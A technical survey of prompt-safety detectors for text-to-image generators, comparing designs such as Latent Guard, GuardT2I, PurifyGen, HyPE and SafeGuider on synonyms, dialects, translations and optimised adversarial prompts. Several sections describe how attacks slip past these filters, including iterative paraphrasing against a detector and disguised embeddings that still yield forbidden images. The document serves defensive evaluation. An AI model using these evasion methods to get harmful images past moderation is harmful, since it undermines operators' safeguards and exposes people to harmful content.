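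A reconstruction can also contain things the user never wrote. One I2P prompt has a woman in shorts sitting cross-legged on a chair, and the reconstruction describes her as nude. The encoder may associate the rest of the prompt, which names an artist, with nudity, in which case the warning is useful. Or the language model may have filled a gap with likely text. An operator who shows users such a sentence as the reason for a refusal would accuse some of them of requests they didn't make.

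The two models together have 538 million parameters, about half as many as Stable Diffusion 1.5, and take 0.059 seconds per prompt. That is roughly 60 times as long as Latent Guard's mapping layer takes and a sixth of the time Liu and colleagues measured for a language model with 7 billion parameters, though each team used its own hardware. The check runs while the generator is drawing and can stop it early, so the user doesn't notice the delay. The language model was trained to interpret one encoder's embeddings, so it must be retrained on millions of captions to work with a generator that uses a different encoder.

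### Comparing each token with two lists

*PurifyGen* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) needs no training. The operator writes a list of unsafe terms, such as "pornography", and a list of safe counterparts, such as "modesty". The generator's own encoder turns each term into a vector once.

The method then examines every token of a prompt separately. Simply measuring the cosine similarity to the unsafe terms would be unreliable, Cao and colleagues argue, because a vector with hundreds of dimensions can be close to both unsafe and safe directions, or to neither. They compare two remainders instead. The first is what is left of the token's vector after removing everything that some combination of the unsafe terms could produce:

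D(C, p) = |(I − P) p|, with P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ.

Here p is the token's vector and C is a table with one column for each unsafe term. The matrix P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the directions of those terms, and I leaves a vector unchanged. The second remainder, D(R, p), uses the table R of safe terms. A token counts as risky if D(C, p) is no larger than D(R, p), meaning that the unsafe terms account for it at least as well as the safe ones do. Cao and colleagues print I − C instead of I − P, but they describe the operation as a projection, and I − C is undefined unless the number of unsafe terms equals the number of dimensions in the vectors.

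The invented two-dimensional vectors from earlier show the effect. Suppose the unsafe list contains only "murder", (3, 4), and the safe list contains only "picnic", (4, −3).

| Token | Remainder after "murder" | Remainder after "picnic" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| homicide (4, 3) | 1.4 | 4.8 | risky |
| boxing (5, 0) | 4.0 | 3.0 | safe |

"Boxing" has a similarity of 0.60 to "murder", and a filter based on that number alone needs a threshold to decide whether 0.60 is too high. Comparing against the safe list removes the need for a threshold. Examining tokens one by one also keeps the harmless words in a sentence from hiding the harmful one, a problem that Latent Guard solves with trained attention weights.

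The rule works poorly on words unrelated to either list. It has no neutral label, so it must count even "the" and "man" as risky or safe. Suppose the vectors have a third dimension, in which "murder" and "picnic" are both 0, and a neutral token has the vector (0.3, 0.1, 5). Its remainder is 5.003 for the risky list and 5.007 for the safe list. Neither list explains much of the token, but the risky remainder is slightly smaller, so the token counts as risky.

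Cao and colleagues' method can tolerate some errors of this kind because it repairs risky tokens and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. If a detector instead refused any prompt with a risky token, and wrongly labelled 5% of neutral tokens, it would block about 64% of harmless 20-token prompts. To avoid this, an operator would have to require a minimum gap between the two remainders or a minimum number of risky tokens. The published rule labels only individual tokens and doesn't specify when to refuse a whole prompt.

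Cao and colleagues judge the method by the images generated after the repair, so the accuracy of the labels is an open question. Raw CLIP similarity does poorly on synonym prompts, which gives some reason for caution. The two-list comparison is finer than raw similarity, but it uses the same kind of untrained vectors.

The labelling step should take very little time, as the operator can compute P in advance and the rest is a few multiplications per token. The published time of 9.83 seconds per image covers both labelling and repair. Two methods that only change the generator's weights, and so run at normal speed, took 6.78 seconds.

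### Choosing among the designs

For an operator with a stable policy and a current generator, the evidence is strongest for a classifier on the encoder's output. The classifier is small, the encoder has already done most of the computation, and *InGuard* shows a clear gain over compact external models on five generators.

Lists still handle sudden changes better than a classifier does, but a system can use both. Latent Guard's mapping layer and a classifier can use the same embeddings, so running both adds only milliseconds. The classifier could enforce the standing rules while the list covers new concepts as they come up. Combining them also helps because they miss different kinds of prompts.

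The other designs suit narrower needs. An operator can set up PurifyGen's comparison in an hour for a generator that has no trained detector yet. GuardT2I's reconstruction could help a moderator review a disputed refusal, though the moderator would need to remember that a model wrote the sentence. HyPE is the hardest to recommend at present because its good results depend on a special encoder that generators don't use.

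The published comparisons aren't enough to rank all of these designs. Maljkovic and colleagues tested HyPE against Latent Guard and GuardT2I, and Qi and colleagues tested SafeGuider against GuardT2I, but neither team included the classifier from *InGuard* or the token labels from Cao and colleagues. The table therefore omits detection scores and compares what each design requires and provides.

| Design | Training data | New concept without retraining | What the operator learns | Added cost |
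|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 32,528 pairs of unsafe and safe captions, labelled by concept | Yes, by adding a word or phrase | The closest listed concept | 1.3 million parameters, about 1 millisecond for 578 concepts |
| SafeGuider's recogniser, Qi and colleagues | About 15,900 prompts labelled harmless or harmful | No | One safety score | A three-layer network, at most about 0.04 seconds |
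| Prompt classifier, *InGuard* | Prompts graded by category and severity | No | Severity of sexual content and gore, and which of five characters | 5.8 to 15.8 million parameters |
| HyPE, Maljkovic and colleagues | Harmless prompts for the radius, safe and unsafe pairs for the encoder | No | The most influential words, through an extra step | One number, plus the HySAC encoder |
| GuardT2I, Yang and colleagues | 10 million unlabelled captions | Yes, by adding a word to look for in the reconstruction | A readable reconstruction of the prompt | 538 million parameters, 0.059 seconds |
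| PurifyGen's token labels, Cao and colleagues | None | Yes, by adding an unsafe term and a safe counterpart | Which tokens lean towards the unsafe list | A few multiplications per token, without the repair |

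## Testing on synonyms, paraphrases and euphemisms

Liu and colleagues first tested Latent Guard on reworded prompts, which they made by replacing a single term in each caption, and it did well. When other teams later ran it on prompts from other sources, it usually caught between a fifth and a half of the unsafe ones.

### One term replaced

Liu and colleagues compared Latent Guard on CoPro's explicit and synonym prompts with a word filter, raw CLIP similarity, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and BERTScore, which measures the similarity of two texts by using a language model's vectors to match their tokens. The table covers the 578 training concepts. The word filter and the language model output only yes or no, so they have no AUC.

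| Method | Accuracy, explicit | Accuracy, synonym | Change in recall | AUC, explicit | AUC, synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter | 0.805 | 0.549 | −51 points | none | none |
| Raw CLIP similarity | 0.628 | 0.557 | −14 points | 0.697 | 0.587 |
| BERTScore | 0.632 | 0.549 | −17 points | 0.783 | 0.591 |
| Language model | 0.747 | 0.764 | +3 points | none | none |
| Latent Guard | 0.868 | 0.828 | −8 points | 0.985 | 0.914 |

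The recall column follows from the accuracies. Both test sets have the same safe half, so a one-point drop in accuracy from one set to the other means a two-point drop in recall on the unsafe half.

On the 145 held-out concepts, the word filter lost 83 points of recall, so it caught at most 17% of the synonym prompts. It lost less on the training concepts, probably because the longer list happens to contain more of the replacement terms. Latent Guard lost 8 or 9 points in both groups. This is the best evidence for the method, since the same synonyms make a word filter miss most prompts.

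The accuracies alone don't show how many synonym prompts Latent Guard caught. They are compatible with any recall from 66% to 92%, depending on how many safe prompts it blocked. The AUCs narrow this down if one assumes that the scores of safe prompts follow a bell curve and those of unsafe prompts follow another of the same width, shifted upwards by d standard deviations. Then

AUC = Φ(d / √2) and recall = Φ(d − t),

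where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and t is the threshold, measured in standard deviations above the average safe prompt. The false positive rate is 1 − Φ(t). The AUCs of 0.985 and 0.914 give distances of 3.07 for explicit prompts and 1.93 for synonyms. A threshold of 0.65 then produces accuracies of 0.867 and 0.821, within a point of the published ones. At that threshold the detector catches about 90% of the synonym prompts and blocks about a quarter of the safe rewrites.

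The language model did slightly better on synonyms than on explicit prompts. Liu and colleagues asked it whether each prompt was unsafe and gave it no blacklist, so the exact word mattered little. The model was WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, a small open model whose maker had removed refusals from its training data, so its accuracy of 0.764 is a poor guide to what such checks can do now.

CoPro's labels may also have lowered the language model's score. One synonym prompt describes a painting of a Victorian-era prostitute gazing out of a window. The model let it through, as many moderators would, but this counts as a miss under CoPro's labels.

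### What the synonym test leaves out

Mixtral wrote each caption to depict its concept, so the words around the replaced term often indicate the concept too. For "physical abuse", the test prompt is "Brutalization is evident in the bruised faces and clothing of the shelter residents." A detector can react to the bruised faces even if it doesn't recognize "brutalization". The caption for "labor trafficking" describes people chained to their workstations, and the one for "indecent exposure" describes a man sunbathing without clothes.

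One way to measure this effect is to delete the replaced term and score what remains. If the AUC stayed near 0.9, the test would mostly measure how well the detector uses the surrounding words. That ability helps against careless users, but a user trying to get past the filter can reword the surrounding text too.

The test also excludes euphemisms, because Liu and colleagues instructed Mixtral to find a synonym with "the same level of severity and negative impact" as the original. A euphemism is milder by definition, so under this instruction "slain" can replace "murdered" but "taken care of" cannot.

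The synonym scores therefore apply only to harsh near-equivalents of a listed word, in captions whose other words still describe the harm. Users who reword their own prompts also use milder words and remove other descriptions of the harm.

### Unsafe Diffusion and I2P

Liu and colleagues also tested the five methods on two existing collections, using the 578 training concepts as the blacklist. One collection, I2P, is closer to evasive wording than CoPro because many of its prompts contain no explicit words. Its harmless examples are photo captions from the COCO dataset.

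| Method | Unsafe Diffusion, accuracy | Unsafe Diffusion, AUC | I2P with captions, accuracy | I2P with captions, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter | 0.472 | none | 0.485 | none |
| Raw CLIP similarity | 0.726 | 0.641 | 0.526 | 0.299 |
| BERTScore | 0.699 | 0.749 | 0.671 | 0.697 |
| Language model | 0.752 | none | 0.650 | none |
| Latent Guard | 0.794 | 0.873 | 0.701 | 0.749 |

The researchers tuned each method's threshold, if it had one, on the dataset they were testing. The accuracies are therefore close to the best each method could reach, and an operator without labelled traffic can't expect to match them. The tuning also favours Latent Guard over the language model, which has no threshold, and Latent Guard leads by only four or five points.

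The AUCs are the better guide, and Latent Guard's falls from 0.914 on synonyms to 0.749 on I2P.

Raw CLIP similarity has an AUC of 0.299 on I2P, which is much worse than guessing. A typical photo caption was closer to the blacklisted concepts than a typical unsafe prompt was. This may be because captions are short and plain, like the concepts, while many I2P prompts are neither. Latent Guard's training evidently overcame most of this problem, but the result shows that a difference in style between safe and unsafe prompts can raise or lower a score.

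### Counting blocked prompts as safe pictures

Liu and colleagues generated an image for every prompt in Unsafe Diffusion and I2P, replaced the image with a blank one if a method had blocked the prompt, and ran the classifiers NudeNet and Q16 on the results. On Unsafe Diffusion, the classifiers flagged 47.1% of the images without any filter, 31.5% with the word filter, 13.8% with the language model and 2.9% with Latent Guard. On I2P, Latent Guard reduced the share from 36.5% to 6.6%.

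The score counts every blocked prompt as a success, even a harmless one, so a filter that blocked everything would produce only blank images and get a perfect 0%. A score of 2.9% is therefore not very informative by itself. Without a filter, 439 of the images from Unsafe Diffusion's 932 prompts were flagged as unsafe, and 2.9% of 932 is 27. Two different hypothetical filters could both reach that number.

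| Filter | Prompts blocked | Flagged images left | Score | Flagged share of the images it let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks only prompts that lead to flagged images | 412 | 27 | 2.9% | 5% |
| Blocks prompts at random | 875 | 27 | 2.9% | 47% |

Latent Guard is much closer to the first filter, since a random filter couldn't reach an accuracy of 0.794 on the same prompts, but the score doesn't show how close. The last column distinguishes the two filters, and an operator would also want to know how many harmless prompts still produced a picture.

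The same flaw distorts a comparison in the supplement, where Liu and colleagues test Latent Guard against a version of Stable Diffusion that other researchers had retrained to avoid nudity. The classifiers flagged 32.1% of the retrained model's images on Unsafe Diffusion prompts and 31.2% on I2P prompts. That model generates a picture for every prompt, so blank images never improve its score. Its images were also checked by Q16, which flags many disturbing things besides nudity.

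### Results from other teams

Maljkovic and colleagues compared their detector HyPE, which draws a boundary around harmless prompts, with Latent Guard and other methods on several collections. Three of these pair each unsafe prompt with a harmless version. ViSU has 5,000 test pairs. The other two use 182 prompts from the SneakyPrompt collection and 905 explicit prompts from the MMA collection, and the team had GPT-4.1 write the harmless versions. A harmless version can be very close to the unsafe prompt. One in the SneakyPrompt set describes a woman in red lingerie dancing with a man.

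The table gives the share of unsafe prompts each detector caught and, in brackets, the share of harmless twins it blocked. The bracketed figures are approximate because they are calculated from the published precision and recall, which have only two decimals.

| Detector | ViSU | SneakyPrompt | MMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 52% (14%) | 41% (4%) | 81% (4%) |
| Off-the-shelf text classifier | 80% (34%) | 93% (46%) | 96% (61%) |
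| GuardT2I | 77% (83%) | 95% (88%) | 92% (67%) |
| HyPE | 98% (2%) | 93% (44%) | 92% (2%) |

On SneakyPrompt, HyPE and Latent Guard separated harmful prompts from their harmless twins about equally well, with AUCs of about 0.88 and 0.86 by the bell-curve formulas. HyPE's recall was 93% against Latent Guard's 41%, but most of that difference comes from their different thresholds. HyPE caught about 169 of the 182 harmful prompts and blocked about 80 harmless twins, while Latent Guard caught about 75 and blocked about 7.

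HyPE led on ViSU, but it had an advantage there because Maljkovic and colleagues had fitted its radius to harmless ViSU prompts and chosen its one setting on ViSU's validation data. Its lead was smaller on MMA. On I2P it led by 66% to 35%, but this was measured on only 340 prompts, which the team selected because they scored high for nudity or other inappropriate content.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, compared detectors at the same false-positive rate by setting each one's threshold to block 5% of 300 harmless prompts. Latent Guard caught 20% to 25% of I2P's nudity prompts and 19% to 21% of its violence prompts, depending on the generator. GuardT2I caught 48% to 55% of the nudity prompts and 17% to 18% of the violence prompts.

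Li and colleagues' rival method examines the generator's internal activity during the first 15 of 50 denoising steps. It caught at least 95% of the nudity prompts and 83% of the violence prompts. The harm in I2P prompts can therefore be detected early in image generation, even when a prompt detector misses it.

The only outside test of Latent Guard by researchers with no competing detector of their own also found low recall. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, ran Latent Guard at its default threshold on 2,216 risky prompts from a public benchmark with 14 subcategories of harm. It caught 37.3% of them and blocked 3.8% of 2,400 harmless prompts, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.85. OpenAI's moderation service, which checks text for harmful content, caught 30.0% of the risky prompts and blocked 0.2% of the harmless ones.

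### Why the scores differ so much

Much of the gap comes from the threshold. Liu and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.749 on I2P. If the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow bell curves of equal width, that AUC puts the centers of the curves 0.95 standard deviations apart. Recall would then be 24% at a false positive rate of 5%, and Li and colleagues found 19% to 25%. In the test by Maljkovic and colleagues, Latent Guard blocked 16% of ordinary captions. At that false positive rate, recall would be 48%, somewhat above the 35% they measured on their selected subset.

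The image score also fits. The drop from 36.5% to 6.6% means that Latent Guard blocked the prompts behind 82% of I2P's flagged images. By the same formulas, catching 82% of I2P would mean a false positive rate of about 49%. The true rate may have been lower, because the prompts that lead to flagged images may be easier to recognise than the rest. But the calculation suggests that the good image score depended on a threshold that blocked a large share of ordinary captions. Latent Guard's good and bad results on I2P are therefore mostly compatible, and an operator who needs few false alarms should expect the bad ones.

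The threshold doesn't explain why the AUC falls from 0.914 to 0.749. One cause is probably the training data, since prompts for image generators often look nothing like CoPro's short captions. For example, a harmless prompt in Kim and colleagues' paper describes an unmade bed and then lists a lens, an aperture, film grain and "8k".

A weak encoder seems a less likely cause of the missed prompts. Li and colleagues tested Latent Guard on five generators, including Z-Image, which belongs to the same family as Z-Image-Turbo, a model with a 4-billion-parameter encoder. Latent Guard caught 22% of the nudity prompts on Z-Image and 20% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which uses CLIP. If the team attached the detector to Z-Image's own encoder, the richer embeddings hardly helped. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 share a text encoder, yet Latent Guard's scores on them differ by a fraction of a point, so small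 differences in these results mean little.

Gaps in the blacklist also cause misses, since Latent Guard largely fails to detect concepts that aren't on it. CoPro's concepts cover seven categories of harm, and the benchmark that Kim and colleagues used has 14 subcategories. Counting the misses by subcategory would show how many a longer list could catch.

Most of the outside results come from teams that were promoting their own detectors and had little reason to get the best performance from Latent Guard. Such baseline scores can vary widely, as they do for GuardT2I. The three teams that tested it on I2P each used their own selection of prompts.

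| Test of GuardT2I on I2P | Unsafe prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| HyPE comparison | 26% | 23% |
| SafeGuider comparison | 75% of sexual prompts, 66% of others | 48% |
| Matched-threshold comparison | 48% to 55% of nudity prompts, 17% to 18% of violence prompts | 5% |

A difference in threshold can't explain the gap between GuardT2I's results in the first and last rows. Lowering the threshold can only raise both rates, but GuardT2I blocked far more harmless prompts in the first test while catching about half as many unsafe ones as it did for nudity in the last. The different selections of prompts might explain some of this, and differences in how the teams set up the detector probably explain more. The off-the-shelf text classifier was more consistent. It caught 65% of I2P prompts in the HyPE comparison and 52% to 75% in the SafeGuider comparison, and blocked 35%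 to 39% of captions.

The neutral test is the most important one for Latent Guard. Latent Guard had a recall of 37% with few false alarms in that test, so the low figures aren't only due to rivals running it badly.

### Automatic paraphrases

Maljkovic and colleagues also tested rewording of longer passages with StyleAttack, a 2021 method that uses a paraphrasing model based on GPT-2, an early language model, to rewrite part of a prompt in another style. The attack tries each rewrite on the detector and uses the result to guide the next one, so each detector was tested on prompts tailored to evade it. The table gives the results when the attack rewrote 40% of each prompt.

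| Detector | ViSU, caught before | ViSU, caught after | I2P subset, got through | NSFW-56k, got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 52% | 0% | 95% | 94% |
| Off-the-shelf text classifier | 80% | 65% | 72% | 82% |
| HyPE | 98% | 67% | 51% | 27% |

Latent Guard's 0% on ViSU looks suspicious because it caught 5% or 6% of the prompts in the other two sets, and two other detectors in the comparison also scored exactly zero on ViSU. Even so, its failure on all three sets suggests that a patient attacker who can see its decisions can almost always find a wording that passes.

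The test may overstate the danger, because it counted a rewrite as successful whenever the detector let it through. A GPT-2 paraphrase can easily lose the harmful content, and a detector is right to pass such a prompt. Maljkovic and colleagues defend HyPE on these grounds, reporting that the prompts that got past it in a separate attack aimed at its boundary had mostly lost their harmful meaning. The same could be true of many paraphrases that beat Latent Guard. Generating images from those paraphrases would show how many are still harmful.

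An operator can also make this attack harder by limiting how many near-identical prompts a user may submit, since the method depends on repeated attempts.

### Dialects and translations

Many people reword prompts because they write in a dialect or another language, not because they want to evade a filter. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite their prompts in five varieties of English. As a control, they added random spelling mistakes to the standard version until its CLIP embedding was as far from the original as the dialect version's.

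| Version of the risky prompts | Caught by Latent Guard | Change from standard English | Change with spelling mistakes instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 37.3% | | |
| African American Vernacular English | 52.4% | +15.1 points | −3.6 points |
| Chicano English | 45.2% | +7.9 points | −2.6 points |
| Colloquial Singaporean English | 41.9% | +4.7 points | −2.6 points |
| Jamaican English | 41.7% | +4.4 points | −1.4 points |
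| Indian English | 34.6% | −2.7 points | −1.8 points |

Four of the five dialects raised recall, while spelling mistakes lowered it slightly. For African American Vernacular English, scores rose for both harmless and risky prompts, but more for the harmless ones. The false positive rate went from 3.8% to 8.1%, while the implied AUC stayed at about 0.85, so Latent Guard had become no better at telling risky prompts from harmless ones. The higher scores have the same effect as a stricter threshold for people who write in this dialect.

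Kim and colleagues conclude that the filters respond to features of the dialects themselves. But the rewriting may also have made the prompts coarser. In one, an "exhausted" boy became "tired as hell". Such wording would raise Latent Guard's scores if the filter partly detects a grim mood, which it could have learned to do because CoPro's safe prompts are cheerful. The two effects can't be separated in this test because GPT-5.4 wrote all the dialect prompts and no native speakers checked them.

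Translated prompts are harder to classify. Maljkovic and colleagues translated the ViSU test prompts into Spanish, French and Italian. In Spanish, Latent Guard caught 38% of the unsafe prompts and blocked about 20% of the harmless ones. The figures were 25% and about 14% in French, and 50% and about 33% in Italian. In French and Italian, Latent Guard was only modestly better than blocking prompts at random. HyPE still caught 84% to 90% of the unsafe prompts, but its false positive rate rose from about 2% in English to between 24% and 33%.

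### Indirect wording and euphemisms

SafeGuider's recogniser, the small classifier on the end-of-text vector, has the best results on indirect wording. Qi and colleagues tested it on I2P, SneakyPrompt and META. META comes from an automated search for prompts that get past safety checks, using methods that include implicit expressions and euphemisms. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts that got through, so lower is better.

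| Detector | META, sexual | META, other | I2P, sexual | I2P, other | SneakyPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 96.9% | 99.2% | 91.0% | 97.4% | 33.0% |
| Off-the-shelf text classifier | 37.9% | 37.0% | 25.0% | 47.7% | 6.7% |
| GuardT2I | 26.3% | 31.2% | 25.5% | 33.7% | 6.5% |
| SafeGuider's recogniser | 2.1% | 1.3% | 5.5% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

SafeGuider's worst result was 5.5%, on sexual prompts from I2P. On two other generators, the figure was 5.4% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 6.4% for FLUX.1. Qi and colleagues didn't include Latent Guard, but its best recall on I2P in the outside tests was 35%, compared with at least 94% for SafeGuider.

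The META result shows that a classifier can learn to recognise indirect wording when its training data contains some. The classifier was trained on about 80% of the collection and tested on the rest, so the result doesn't show that it would recognise euphemisms from other sources.

I2P is a fairer test, but the recogniser's result on it looks suspiciously high. The recogniser blocked 98.6% of I2P's non-sexual prompts, although NudeNet and Q16 flagged only about 36% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from I2P as a whole. Either the image classifiers miss many harmful images, or the recogniser blocks many prompts that would have produced harmless ones.

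The second possibility could come from the difference in style between SafeGuider's harmless and harmful training prompts. One harmful prompt that Qi and colleagues print ends with the names of a digital artist and an art website. A classifier could learn to treat such endings, which are common in I2P, as a sign that a prompt is unsafe. The SneakyPrompt result is harder to explain this way. SafeGuider let through only 2.8% of the prompts in that collection, although the examples that Maljkovic and colleagues print from it are plain sentences in the style of captions.

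None of these collections isolates euphemisms. Testing euphemisms would require prompts that use each phrase in both of its senses, such as a gang that has "taken care of" a witness and a nurse who has "taken care of" a patient. The labels would also have to be based on the generated images, because the gang prompt doesn't need to be blocked if the generator draws a healthy witness.

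## Testing on text optimised to mislead the detector

Unlike euphemisms and paraphrases, optimised prompts often make no sense to a human reader, because the search that produces them usually yields a string of word fragments, alone or attached to a normal sentence. Liu and colleagues expected a detector that works from embeddings to catch such text, and this was a large part of their argument for Latent Guard.

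### The argument from the shared encoder

The reasoning has four steps:

1. The image model never receives the words of a prompt, only the encoder's table of embeddings.
2. Text that yields a forbidden picture must therefore produce a table much like that of the forbidden phrase.
3. The detector works from the same table.
4. So a detector that recognises the forbidden phrase should also recognise the disguised text, whatever it looks like on the page.

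The claim about the image model's input is true of these generators. Whether the detector works from the same table depends on the operator. It uses a different table if the operator runs HyPE's special encoder alongside the original one, or checks prompts with CLIP when the generator uses a newer encoder. The claim that similar pictures require similar tables is doubtful.

The argument also implies that checking the wording alone should fail. Liu and colleagues warned that optimised text could get harmful content past a language model because the text looks innocuous.

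### Latent Guard's own tests

CoPro's optimised prompts replace the concept with text found by a search and keep the rest of the caption. Liu and colleagues then repeated the test with three other attack methods, Ring-A-Bell, SneakyPrompt and P4D. The table gives the accuracy of each detector.

| Method | CoPro, training concepts | CoPro, held-out concepts | Ring-A-Bell | SneakyPrompt | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
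| Word filter | 0.587 | 0.494 | 0.687 | 0.528 | 0.582 |
| Raw CLIP similarity | 0.504 | 0.533 | 0.325 | 0.405 | 0.280 |
| BERTScore | 0.509 | 0.512 | 0.628 | 0.488 | 0.484 |
| Language model | 0.867 | 0.862 | 0.793 | 0.718 | 0.788 |
| Latent Guard | 0.829 | 0.819 | 0.870 | 0.806 | 0.801 |

On the training concepts, Latent Guard's recall was about 8 points lower for optimised prompts than for explicit ones, the same drop as for synonyms. This supports the argument, since the layer never saw an optimised prompt in training.

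The language model was expected to be the easy target, but it beat Latent Guard on CoPro. Its accuracy was also higher on optimised prompts than on explicit ones (0.747), which corresponds to 24 percentage points more recall. Perhaps the garbled text looked suspicious. Text found by search can also contain recognisable explicit words, as in some of the examples from Qi and colleagues and Maljkovic and colleagues.

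As in the synonym test, the unchanged part of the caption can also reveal the harm. In one prompt the search disguised the word "hooligan", but the caption still describes people hurling projectiles at officers during a protest, which a detector can catch without decoding the disguised word.

Gaps in the blacklist also reduce accuracy more when prompts are disguised. When Liu and colleagues kept only a tenth of the held-out concepts on the list, accuracy on optimised prompts fell from 0.819 to 0.571. Accuracy on explicit prompts with the same short list was 0.620.

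### Results from other teams

Maljkovic and colleagues tested detectors on two sets of optimised prompts. They made the first from the MMA collection by running the attack against HySAC, HyPE's own encoder. They made the second with an automatic tool, aimed at Stable Diffusion, that disguised sensitive words in ViSU prompts until the prompts passed a word filter. The table shows the share of optimised prompts caught and, in brackets, the approximate share of harmless prompts blocked, which is calculated from the published precision and recall.

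| Detector | Optimised MMA prompts | Optimised ViSU prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf text classifier | 99% (61%) | 65% (40%) |
| Latent Guard | 80% (5%) | 18% (19%) |
| GuardT2I | 10% (0%) | 71% (98%) |
| HyPE | 93% (2%) | 67% (2%) |

Latent Guard's results are the reverse of what the shared-encoder argument predicts. Latent Guard caught 80% of the disguised prompts in the MMA set, almost the same as the 81% it caught without the disguise, even though the argument doesn't cover this attack, which targeted a different encoder. The ViSU set was aimed at Stable Diffusion, which is the case the argument describes, but recall fell from 52% to 18% and Latent Guard blocked harmless prompts as often as harmful ones.

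As with the automatic paraphrases, some of the disguised prompts that Latent Guard let through may no longer produce anything harmful.

Yang, Shi and colleagues, a different team from the one behind GuardT2I, compared seven existing detectors with their own In-Generation Detection (IGD) in *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025). IGD classifies the image model's output at an early denoising step. The team used 647 ordinary unsafe prompts from I2P and applied five attack methods to 200 other I2P prompts, all sexual. They added an equal number of photo captions to each set, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

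| Detector | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, optimised | AUC, ordinary | AUC, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf text classifier | 58.8% | 71.1% | 0.587 | 0.628 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 57.5% | 66.1% | 0.889 | 0.932 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 57.0% | 72.8% | 0.534 | 0.745 |
| Latent Guard | 57.3% | 61.3% | 0.669 | 0.705 |
| GuardT2I | 51.7% | 65.2% | 0.872 | 0.969 |
| IGD | 91.0% | 93.9% | 0.955 | 0.981 |

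GuardT2I's low accuracy comes mostly from its threshold. Its AUC of 0.969 means that it ranks nearly all optimised prompts above the captions. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a better threshold would raise its accuracy to about 91%. The same calculation gives at most 65% for Latent Guard, so no threshold would make it accurate on this test. IGD's lead is probably somewhat inflated, because its training prompts came from the same two sources as the test prompts.

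Every detector in the table did better on optimised prompts than on ordinary ones, partly because the ordinary set covers seven kinds of harm and the optimised prompts cover only sexual content. The undisguised sexual prompts are a fairer comparison. Latent Guard's AUC was 0.669 on those and ranged from 0.671 to 0.796 on the five optimised sets. The disguise didn't lower its AUC in this test, but Latent Guard was already bad at recognising I2P prompts.

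Li and colleagues compared detectors at a fixed false positive rate of 5% and found a stronger version of the same pattern. Latent Guard caught 52% to 66% of the optimised nudity prompts, depending on the attack and the generator, but at most a quarter of I2P's nudity prompts. The next table compares the three studies' results. Its middle columns give the recall each AUC implies at 5% false positives, using the same bell-curve assumption.

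| Attack | AUC, Liu and colleagues | AUC, IGD study | Recall implied by Liu and colleagues | Recall implied by IGD study | Recall measured by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 0.908 | 0.671 | 59% | 15% | 56% to 66% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.955 | 0.786 | 77% | 30% | 52% to 60% |
| P4D | 0.881 | 0.796 | 51% | 32% | 55% to 56% |

Li and colleagues' figures are much closer to those of Liu and colleagues, which leaves the IGD study as the outlier. The starting prompts probably explain this. The IGD study disguised prompts from I2P, where Latent Guard does poorly anyway, and some of their original style may remain. An operator who needs few false alarms should probably expect Latent Guard to catch about half of the optimised nudity prompts, and fewer if the original prompts were of a kind it already tends to miss.

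### Similar pictures from different embeddings

Liu and colleagues' search was meant to give each optimised prompt the same embedding as the original. If it had succeeded, raw CLIP similarity would separate safe prompts from optimised ones as well as it separates them from explicit ones. Instead, its AUC fell from 0.697 on explicit prompts to 0.504 on optimised ones. On P4D prompts it was 0.145, so in about 85% of random pairs the safe prompt was closer to the blacklisted concepts than the optimised prompt was. At least by this measure, the optimised prompts' embeddings do not resemble that of the forbidden phrase.

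A prompt whose embedding differs from that of a forbidden phrase can still produce similar pictures, because the image model doesn't respond equally to every part of the embedding. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the embedding is a table of 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers, and the attention weights can make whole rows irrelevant. The prompt only has to match the forbidden phrase in the parts of the embedding that affect the picture.

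A toy example shows how this defeats a detector. Suppose each vector has three numbers, and the image model responds only to the first two. "Murder" is (3, 4, 0), and the search has found text with the vector (3, 4, 12). The image model responds identically to both, but their cosine similarity is only 25 / (5 × 13), or about 0.38. The harmless "boxing", at (5, 0, 0), has a much higher similarity to "murder", 0.60.

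A detector could learn to ignore the third number, or to treat a large value as a warning, but it would need training examples in which that number varies. Latent Guard learned from ordinary English captions, where that number would always be close to zero.

Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used t-SNE to plot I2P's sexual prompts and Ring-A-Bell's versions of them in two dimensions. The two groups were clearly separate in the prompt embeddings but overlapped strongly in the noise that the image model predicted while generating images. The plots cover only one attack on one kind of content, and t-SNE can exaggerate gaps, but the results agree with the CLIP scores above.

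Yang and colleagues conclude that this shift in the embeddings lets optimised prompts escape detectors that use those embeddings. Their scores don't show this for Latent Guard, whose AUC was higher on the Ring-A-Bell prompts (0.786) than on the undisguised ones (0.669). A prompt far from ordinary unsafe prompts escapes detection only if it is also on the safe side of the detector's boundary, which depends on what the detector learned about that region, if anything.

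Qi and colleagues compared the end-of-text vectors of different groups of prompts using a statistic that is 0 when two groups have the same distribution and grows as they differ. It was 0.496 between harmless captions and naturally reworded harmful prompts, 0.993 between harmless captions and optimised prompts, and 1.000 between reworded and optimised prompts. By this measure, optimised prompts are twice as far from harmless captions as reworded prompts are, so they should be easy to detect if their location in the embedding space is known.

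SafeGuider's recogniser was trained partly on optimised prompts from the MMA collection, and it missed 1.12% of the held-out prompts from that collection. It missed only 0.46% of the P4D prompts, which came from a method not represented in its training data, while GuardT2I missed 11%, the off-the-shelf text classifier 15% and OpenAI's moderation service 70%. Its near-perfect score on the Ring-A-Bell prompts is less informative, because GuardT2I and the text classifier also missed under 2% of those prompts.

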